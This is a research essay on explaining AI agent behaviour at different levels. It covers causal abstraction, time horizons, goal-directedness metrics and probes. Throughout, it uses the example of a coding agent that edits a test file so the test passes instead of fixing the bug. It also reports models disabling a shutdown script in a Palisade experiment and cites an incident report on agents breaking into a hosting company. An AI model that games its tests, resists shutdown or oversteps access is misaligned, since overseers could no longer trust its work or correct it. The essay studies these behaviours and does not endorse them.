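Following the ε-machine, we could define an agent's macro-states precisely by grouping two contexts together if each possible future behaviour is equally likely after both. Under this definition, two models with different circuits could have the same macro-states. Nobody can sample enough continuations from every context to construct this machine for a real agent. A researcher would have to consider only a few kinds of outcome, such as whether the agent edits the program, edits the test or gives up, and group contexts in which the probabilities of those outcomes are approximately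 equal.

### Can the higher level be more informative?

Erik Hoel makes a bolder claim than Woodward or Rosas. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that a higher-level description can carry more causal information than a complete lower-level one, which he calls causal emergence. His measure is effective information. We set a system to each of its n states equally often, and measure how much the next state tells us about the state we chose:

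EI = (1/n) · Σ_i D_KL(row i ‖ average row)

Row i lists the probabilities of moving from state i to each state, and D_KL, measured in bits, is the divergence that Macar and colleagues used to compare outcomes.

Suppose a system has four states. Each of the first three leads at random to one of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. Its effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states, we get two states that always lead to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit because merging has removed the noise. Hoel compares this to choosing a good code for sending messages down a noisy line.

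By this measure, the lumpable agent shows no causal emergence. The four-state table has about 0.81 bits of effective information and the two-state version only about 0.69, even though the two-state version predicts the letters perfectly.

The main criticism of effective information is that it gives every state equal weight. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research, reports the objection that there is no empirical basis for preferring this distribution to any other. In the long run, the agent in the table spends only a sixth of its time in A, yet the measure gives A1 and A2 half the total weight. The survey also cites the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, who argues that Hoel has shown something about our explanations but has not found new causal powers at the higher level. This criticism seems right. Effective information may help a researcher choose between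 descriptions, but closure is a better test of whether a description can stand on its own.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Closure tells us whether a set of macro-states is self-contained, but interpretability researchers often want to know something more specific, such as whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction addresses this question. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the algorithm H and the network L as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each one from others. They then need a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

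τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same answer.

Their example is an algorithm that takes four binary digits and checks whether two comparisons agree. B1 is 1 if the first two digits are equal, B2 is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are the same. A small neural network performs the same task. It has one hidden unit that is active when the first digit is larger than the second and another that is active when it is smaller, but no single unit for B1. The proposed map sets B1 to 1 if these two units have equal values.

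An interchange intervention tests this map. When the network receives the digits 0, 0, 1, 0, it should output "no", because the first pair is equal and the second is not. Researchers then run the network on 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair is unequal, and copy the values of the two units for B1 into the first run. If those units carry B1, both comparisons should now come out unequal and the output should change to "yes", which it does. This is activation patching with the result predicted in advance. Researchers score a proposed match by its interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

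Even when a high-level description matches a network exactly under interventions, its variables can be chosen in more than one way. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can translate the same algorithm into a model in which one variable computes the whole answer and the output copies it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each high-level variable is. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version of the theory, requires each variable to have its own separate set of units.

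Geiger and colleagues assume for simplicity that influence never runs in a circle, but they add that a system with loops can sometimes be unrolled in time. An agent's trajectory already has this form, since later steps can't affect earlier ones. A researcher could therefore describe the coding agent's search as an algorithm, with a variable that records which repairs the agent has ruled out, and locate that variable partly in the context and partly in the activations. If the algorithm is right, copying the variable's value from another episode should make the agent avoid the repairs that failed in that episode.

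### Any algorithm can fit any network

Causal abstraction becomes much less informative if researchers may use any map they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that performs the task. The assumptions are that:

1. the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
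2. no layer loses any information about the input
3. every layer has some state that would produce each possible output
4. the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables
5. the network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because each hidden state identifies its input completely. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and select a hidden state that makes the network give that output. The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network contributes little besides a record of the input.

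Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names appears twice and then gives the other one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and trained a non-linear neural network as the map.

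The map reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. It also aligned the algorithm, though less closely, with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. An eight-layer map fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to perform the task only after about 3,000 steps.

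In a second experiment, a small network compared two pairs of vectors in the same way as the four-digit example. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the algorithm fitted the early layers better than the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so it may not show where the network makes the comparison. Another algorithm, which only stores the first vector, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm. The theorem does not guarantee that a given map will find the match.

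### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. In the sentence task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as it should in a test of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe the assumption. Their intuition is that the sentence-task result supports it, but they admit that they cannot justify this. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model. Some researchers have found evidence that networks store certain information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

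*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also find false matches, by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. A somewhat more flexible map even made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

Another restriction is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. This is encouraging, because changing the names should break a map that has memorised them but not one that has found a real variable. They also suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though nobody has agreed on how much accuracy should justify a given increase in complexity.

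In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) approach that trade-off through the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that any small change makes it worse. They score an explanation E by log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability it gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity, and they count E as hard to vary if no small edit would improve this score. A map that can match a network to any algorithm is easy to vary, because a researcher could replace the algorithm with a rival, retrain the map and report the same success.

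The same danger arises when a researcher uses a powerful enough tool to read an agent's "goal" from its activations. A useful control is to apply the tool to an untrained model, or to look for a goal the agent plainly doesn't have. If the tool finds a goal in either case, the first result is weak evidence about the agent.

### A constant failure rate

A well-known higher-level account of agents can now be put to these tests. The research organisation METR measures how an agent's success depends on how long a task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like a radioactive substance, with a half-life T:

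success(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Under Ord's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. From the 59-minute estimate, the formula predicts 19 minutes for 80 per cent success, which is within the margin of error, and less than a minute for 99 per cent.

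Ord suggested that such a simple curve might fit because a task may be a long series of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task. Each extra minute would then multiply the chance of success by the same factor. He inferred that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord called the evidence only suggestive because he had compared the curves informally.

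### What later data showed

In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and found that the rate appeared to fall. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord accepted this the next month and concluded that agents probably don't have a constant half-life. On this view, the longer an agent has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

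Zhao argues that these curves cannot show this, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 120 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate is 48 per cent on one-hour tasks, 28 per cent on two-hour tasks and 13 per cent on four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that fits the first figure would predict 23 and 5 per cent for the others. The failure rate seems to fall with time, even though it is constant on every task, because the agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy group. Ord had warned of this in a footnote to his original paper.

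Running the same task repeatedly helps to distinguish these explanations. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 28 per cent of the time, the same success rate as for one run of a two-hour task. The two rates match for any mixture of constant failure rates, because doubling the length and requiring two successes both square the success rate on each task. If the failure rate rises during a task, two successes should be as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long, or more than twice as long if the failure rate falls.

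Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls. In the earlier of two data releases, pairs of runs started at different times suggested a rising failure rate for the five strongest models. In the later release, they suggested a rising rate for three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, they did so for none of ten models. These results come from a single-author preprint and depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. The argument that the curves alone cannot settle the question is much more secure than the estimates.

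### Does the model explain?

Under Ord's model, once we know how long a task takes a person, everything else about the task is conditionally irrelevant to whether the agent succeeds. Repeated runs show that this is false. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's runs on a given task ended the same way in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. So tasks of the same length still differ greatly in how likely the agent is to succeed. Human time groups together tasks that lead to different outcomes, as A did once editing code had become riskier than reading it.

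The half-life could still be useful as a summary, because it gives a rough forecast for a new task from the same collection without any analysis of circuits. But the forecast depends on the mixture of tasks. The same curve can also come from constant, rising or, in some cases, falling failure rates, so it does not support Ord's further suggestion that agents fail because they can't recover from mistakes.

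METR's data also contain no interventions on task length. The four-hour tasks are different from the one-hour tasks, so they may be harder for reasons unrelated to length. Zhao recommends giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs, and inserting errors to see whether the agents recover. For the coding agent, an engineer could keep the bug the same and vary how many routine changes the agent has to make before reaching it. This would show whether length itself makes failure more likely. It would not show why the agent changes the test, because a failure rate does not separate that episode from those in which the agent gives up. If the scoring program checks only that the test passes, the episode is counted as a success.

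## Goals as explanations of behaviour

A goal may explain things that a failure rate does not. If the coding agent was trying to make the test pass, that explains why it switched from the program to the test file, and suggests what it would do if someone locked that file. How well this explains the behaviour depends on what "trying" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

### Three meanings of "the agent has a goal"

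To say that an agent has a goal G can mean that:

- G predicts its behaviour, because the agent does what something pursuing G would do
- a state inside the agent represents G and drives its actions
- training rewarded the agent for achieving G.

All three may be true of the coding agent when G is a passing test, but each can also be true without the others.

Perhaps the developers rewarded passing tests, but every bug in training was easy to repair. The agent may then have learned to repair programs, and when it meets a bug that it can't repair, it stops and tells the user. We can predict this agent's behaviour better by assuming that its goal is a correct program than by assuming that its goal is a passing test.

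Another agent might edit tests out of habit. Its training text contained many records in which a programmer updated a test's expected value after repeated failures, and it continues the pattern. No state that represents a passing test drives these edits, and the agent would make them even if they had no effect on the result. An observer who assumes that the agent wants a passing test will still predict its edits well.

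A state representing a passing test may also drive an agent that wrongly takes the test file to be read-only. This agent keeps repairing the program until its time runs out. Anyone who knows its goal but not its mistake will wrongly expect it to edit the test.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a strategy that resembles Newell's knowledge level: treat a system as rational, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably in many circumstances.

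Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything from physics watching a stockbroker order 500 shares. They could predict every movement of the broker's fingers, but they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order. People who favour higher-level explanations similarly object that a list of the circuits active in one episode leaves out that other circuit activity could have produced the same behaviour.

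In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett responds to the worry that goals are only useful fictions. He argues that a pattern is real if the data can be described more compactly than by listing every item, even if the compact description gets some items wrong. For a thousand runs of the coding agent, "it does whatever makes the test pass" plus a list of exceptions might be far shorter than a log of every action. Dennett accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same data, with one tolerating more exceptions for a simpler rule. On his account, one engineer could describe the agent as fixing bugs with occasional lapses, another could describe it as trying to make tests pass, and neither need be mistaken.

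### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They express the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score, and use it to construct model agents that pursue U more or less reliably. When facing a single decision in situation s, a model agent chooses action a with probability

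π_β(a | s) = exp(β · 𝔼[U | a, s]) / Σ_b exp(β · 𝔼[U | b, s])

If β is zero, it picks at random. As β grows, it picks the best action more and more reliably. MEG measures how much better the most accurate of these models predicts the real agent than a random guess among n actions does:

MEG_U(π) = max_β 𝔼_π[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

With several decisions, the terms add up, and the models also have to take account of later choices.

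For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model does the same, and it gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives them −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69.

Suppose an engineer puts the coding agent in the same situation 100 times, where it can either attempt another repair or change the test, and it changes the test 80 times. Its MEG for a passing test is also 0.19. Its MEG for a correct program is the same, because β can be negative, so an agent that avoids an outcome scores as highly as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark avoidance. Even with the minus sign, every goal that favours the edit gets the same score, whether it is passing the test, finishing early or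 typing less. To distinguish between those goals, the engineer has to vary the situation until those goals favour different actions.

The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. Easy goals also provide little evidence. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a small grid beside a cliff. Enlarging the target from one square to as many as four lowered the best policy's score for reaching it, because more policies now reached it. Similarly, an agent that is free to edit tests can easily make them pass, so a pass is weak evidence that it was aiming for one.

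They also prove a result relevant to whether an agent is pursuing its reward. If actions can affect a later outcome T only through an intermediate outcome S, then the agent's MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T, when any utility function over each is allowed. So if the coding agent's actions affect its reward only through the test report, the hypothesis that it wants the reward can never score higher than the hypothesis that it wants a passing report. To tell these goals apart, an engineer would need a case where a passing report and the reward don't always occur together, such as one where the reward program ignores the report.

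### Allowing for what the agent can do

An agent may fail because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (𝔼[R_actual] − 𝔼[R_random]) / (𝔼[R_full] − 𝔼[R_random])

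R is the score on the task. An agent that acts at random has a GD of 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities has a GD of 1, even if those abilities are poor.

In one task, the model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To estimate R_full, Everitt and colleagues have the same model estimate one block's height in a separate task and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers 16.5 and the simulated builder's 17, then GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

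Everitt and colleagues found that every model they tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed below its abilities. The tests date from March and April 2025 and did not include reasoning models, so the scores may not describe current agents.

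A model with a low score may still have goals. Training may have rewarded short answers or finishing quickly, and either could conflict with measuring a block ten times. The formula also assumes that the separate tasks show what the model can do.

An engineer could test separately whether the coding agent can find the faulty line and whether it can repair that line once someone points it out. If it does both reliably but fails at the whole job, it is not using all of its ability. If it can't find the line even when that is its only task, the thirteen failed repairs may have been the best it could do.

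### Whether the agent would adapt

A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but nobody thinks it is trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Agents* that this is because the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider. They count something as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

The paper's example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse chooses a side, reaches it with probability 0.75, and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse repeated trials in which to learn this. If the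 mouse switches to the left, its choices depend on where the cheese is. The experimenter can change the ice in the same way. The mouse must be able to find out about each change, since even a mouse that cares only about cheese can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

By this definition, a policy learned through reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it stops adapting once training ends. Kenton and colleagues count the policy and its training process together as the agent, since training in a different world would have produced a different policy. They likewise count a thermostat and its designers together as an agent. This helps explain why people say a trained model has the goal its training rewarded, even though the adapting happened during training.

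Language model agents complicate this because they can read about a change. An engineer could tell the coding agent that the graders will restore the original test file before checking its work. An agent that edits tests to get a pass should then stop, while one that edits them out of habit should carry on. If the agent stops, its policy takes account of what an edit would achieve, which is what the experiment is meant to detect, even though the agent is applying the same fixed policy to a new context.

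### What behaviour cannot settle

Observing an agent in one environment may not reveal what it would do in another, even if the observer knows its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for a very competent agent that always takes the action its world model rates best for a known utility. The model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment, which Bellot and colleagues call being grounded.

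In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for five equally common types of patient. Two of the types have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of them and treatment 0 for only one. The hospital then starts using the system for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. For the other three types, the original data don't show how either treatment works once their blood pressure is good. Treatment 1 could therefore work for 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 per cent. The system may have learned a model in which treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, or one in which treatment 0 works for 80 per cent and treatment 1 for 40 per cent. Both models fit the original data, so an observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

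The observer can rule out an action only if some other action's worst case is better than its best case. When the outcome Y is either success (1) or failure (0), and the new environment fixes a variable at the value z, an alternative d rules out the action d* if

P_d(Y = 1, z) > P_d*(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

In the example, the data would rule out treatment 0 only if the left side exceeded the right. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so treatment 0 is not ruled out. If nine in ten patients had started with good blood pressure, only a tenth of the outcomes would be unknown, and the data might well rule out a treatment.

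An engineer could therefore know that the coding agent's goal is a passing test without being able to predict whether it will edit tests in a project where a colleague reviews every change. That depends on what the agent expects the colleague to do, and its behaviour in unreviewed projects may not reveal that expectation. Experiments like those with the mouse on ice can provide some of this information, but nobody can try every possible situation in advance. Engineers can also look inside the agent for what it takes to be true.

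### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to move one cell at a time through a grid and reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible. The prompt showed the entire grid as text, so the model did not need to explore or remember. When Arghal and colleagues hid part of the grid, even the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends.

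The researchers tested the model on grids from 7 to 15 cells wide, from open rooms to dense mazes, and compared each of its moves with the best available. Accuracy fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. They then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right and down.

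The next grids included a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of episodes, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A third set of grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up this key in 67 per cent of episodes. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of episodes, compared with 76 per cent on matching grids without a key.

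Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door. The 75 per cent figure is based on few moves, since about 97 per cent of moves on those grids were optimal. Some mistakes would also have gone towards the key by chance. Still, "it wants to reach the goal square" predicts almost everything the model did on these grids except the detours.

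### Decoding maps and plans

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict something from another network's activations, to find out what the model represented. One probe received a cell's coordinates and the activations from the end of the prompt, and predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They applied it to every cell to produce what they call a cognitive map.

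A non-linear probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly, while a linear one identified only 39 per cent on grids 11 cells wide. The maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring cells and often missed walls. On average, the most likely position was less than two steps from the true one.

If the model plans using such a map, moves that are wrong on the real grid should often be optimal on the decoded map, and 58 per cent of them were. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, caused a substantial share of the failures. But the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 for the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, between 61 and 87 per cent were right on the real grid, depending on its size. Arghal and colleagues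 reply that reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps predicted the model's moves better than the real grid did, although extra candidates make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It had to produce them all at once, so it couldn't guess later moves from its own earlier ones. Using activations from before the model's written reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the first five right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent, but it is a weak baseline because routes through a grid often repeat the same move.

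After the reasoning, the probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, but it did worse on sequences of five moves or more than it had before the reasoning. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing an action. The model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, so we would expect the next move to become easier to decode. If this also happens in the coding agent, the same probe could find one "plan" at step 14 before the agent reasons and a different one afterwards.

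### What decoding shows about causes

A probe can show that activations contain information about the goal square, but not that the model uses this information to choose its moves. The prompt contains the whole grid, so traces of it might appear in the activations even if later layers don't use them. Sutter and colleagues could find an algorithm even in untrained models by using non-linear maps, so a useful control would be to train the same probe on a copy of GPT-OSS-20B with random weights.

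Arghal and colleagues tested causation directly with activation patching. They ran the model on pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. In each pair, the two grids had different best moves and the model had moved correctly on both. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer.

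Patching every layer provides weak evidence for the decoded map, because replacing everything the model computed about the grid's tokens is much like showing it the other grid. The failure of single-layer patches doesn't rule out the map, because the information may be spread across layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or later layers may recover it from unpatched tokens. The rhyming experiment provided stronger evidence of a plan, because the model wrote a different line when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features.

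The experiment therefore shows that GPT-OSS-20B acts largely as if it were pursuing the goal square and that its activations contain a rough map and some information about future moves. It doesn't yet show that an internal representation of the goal drives the moves.

### Beliefs and desires inside a network

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability, which would describe AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a test has failed or wanting it to pass. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations that could count as such attitudes. They concede that researchers have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but think complete access to a model's internals helps make up for this. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have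 also proposed that a desire must have content and causal power, and must dispose the system to bring that content about, given what the system believes.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe a method in which researchers list the features of belief, desire and intention, find a state in the network, and name it after the list it satisfies. They argue that this method is too fragile because one state can satisfy several lists.

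Beliefs are easy to confuse with what philosophers call acceptances. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide action and have to fit with other states, so a probe could respond to either. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. If a probe found the coding agent representing "the expected value is wrong" at step 14, it wouldn't show whether the agent believed this or was only assuming it. To find out, an engineer would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see whether the representation changed.

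The philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that the model's planned word in the rhyming experiment is quite like a human intention, partly because the alternative word continues to influence the line. Friedman and Duede offer another reading of the same circuit evidence. They reply that people often choose a plan that keeps a second one available, so this influence could equally be a sign of sophisticated planning.

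Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour, as Krakauer and colleagues did for neuroscience, and varying the model's training, instructions, prompts, tools and context. One of their examples is a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, in which reading and debating changed both the opinions that models stated and the choices they made. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without deciding whether models have beliefs.

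Friedman and Duede's argument is strong against inferring a goal from a single probe. It is weaker against combining probes and patching with the varied tests they recommend, and they don't oppose that combination. Behaviour alone can also fail to distinguish models, since Bellot and colleagues' two medical models would act identically until the new drug arrived. Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard slow progress as appropriate caution.

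### Separating rival motives

People who investigate AI incidents already use motives to explain behaviour. In its August 2026 report on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR explained the agents' conduct partly by their motives.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn against accepting goal-based explanations too readily. They compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test. They see similar problems in work on scheming, where a striking transcript can seem to reveal a motive even though nobody has ruled out simpler explanations.

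In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested two possible motives for AI models' interference with a shutdown. In an earlier experiment by Palisade Research, models working through a series of maths problems learned that the computer would soon shut down, and some disabled the shutdown script and carried on. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, or to finish the problems because the instructions did not make clear whether finishing or allowing the shutdown took priority. Either motive would explain the behaviour under the original instructions, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models they tested then stopped interfering.

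A strong drive for self-preservation should have kept the model resisting after this change, because the new sentence altered what the user wanted but not what the shutdown would do to the model. The model could still have a weak drive that gives way to explicit orders, and the result applies only to this setting. It also bears only on how well goals predict behaviour, because the change of wording doesn't reveal which internal states produced the resistance.

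An engineer could do the same with the coding agent by adding a sentence to the user's request saying that a correct program matters more than a passing test and that the agent should report any bug it can't fix. If the agent still edited tests as often as before, the engineer could reject the idea that it had misunderstood what the user wanted. If the edits stopped, unclear instructions would become the better explanation, and the engineer could fix the problem without examining the network's internals.

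## Policies, strategies and personas between circuits and goals

A goal doesn't specify how an agent will pursue it. Two coding agents may both aim to make a test pass, but one stops trying to fix the program after two failed repairs and the other after thirteen. People describe such differences with words like "policy", "strategy" and "persona", which apply to more than one step but are more specific than a goal.

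### When a policy explains

If we wrote out the coding agent's policy as a table with a row for every context, the row for h_14 would show a high probability of editing the test. That wouldn't explain the edit, because the row only records that the agent tends to do this in that context. The table would also be impossibly long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 contexts of 1,000 tokens.

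A policy begins to explain behaviour when a few variables can replace most of the table. Suppose that a variable m is either "repair the program" or "get a pass", and that

π(a_t | h_t) ≈ π(a_t | m_t, latest observation)

This formula can be wrong about the agent's behaviour, unlike the full table, which just lists that behaviour. It is wrong if two contexts with the same m and the same latest observation lead to different actions. For m to explain a run of steps together, its value also has to last from one step to the next, and changing it has to change the actions.

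### Options

Reinforcement learning has a standard definition for a course of action that lasts several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call it an option and define it by three things:

- an initiation set I, which contains the states where the agent can begin the option
- a policy π, which picks actions while the option lasts
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

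Opening a door is an example of an option. The agent can start it wherever there is a door, follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and stops when the door is open. A single action is also an option, which always ends after one step. When an option ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

Some options depend on their own history. For example, the coding agent's repair option might start whenever a test fails and stop when the test passes or has failed thirteen times. The latest test report isn't enough to determine when this option stops, because the thirteenth "failed" looks just like the first. Sutton and colleagues call an option semi-Markov if its choices can depend on everything that has happened since it began.

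They also point out that when an agent follows options, its action depends on both the current state and the option it is already following. A language model's context contains the whole history, so knowing the option adds no information. The option summarizes the part of the history that matters for the next action. If the model follows an option, it has to work out which one from that history at every step.

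### Subgoals inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for variables of this kind in small networks they trained from scratch. The networks learned to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. In one environment the experts moved around a 7-by-7 grid, and in the other they controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The training data included neither the order nor the square an expert was heading for.

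The grid network, a six-layer transformer, nevertheless represented the current subgoal to some extent. There were four possible subgoals, each a pair of squares to visit in turn, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Linear probes identified the correct subgoal about 30 per cent of the time in the early layers and about 50 per cent from the middle layers onwards. They assigned more probability to it as the expert's moves revealed where it was going.

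To test whether such representations could control behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and trained a matrix U for each subgoal, which changes the residual stream e at one layer:

e ← e + U·e

When they then switched these matrices on in the right order, the network completed sequences longer than any in its training data and combined the subgoals in new orders. The matrices worked best near the middle layer, although probes could still read the subgoal as late as the last layer. A layer where a variable can be read may therefore not be the best layer at which to change it.

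These matrices required labels for the subgoals. The researchers therefore built a second network, the metacontroller, to find subgoals without labels. It summarises the current course of action in a short code z, from which it computes the matrix U, and it updates the code by

z_t = β_t · (new code) + (1 − β_t) · z_(t−1)

If β_t is 0, it keeps the old code, and if β_t is 1, it switches to a new one. Nothing in the training explicitly rewarded rare switching, yet β_t stayed close to 0 for long stretches and rose to about 1 when the expert moved on to its next subgoal. This learned switching rule is close to the stopping condition of an option.

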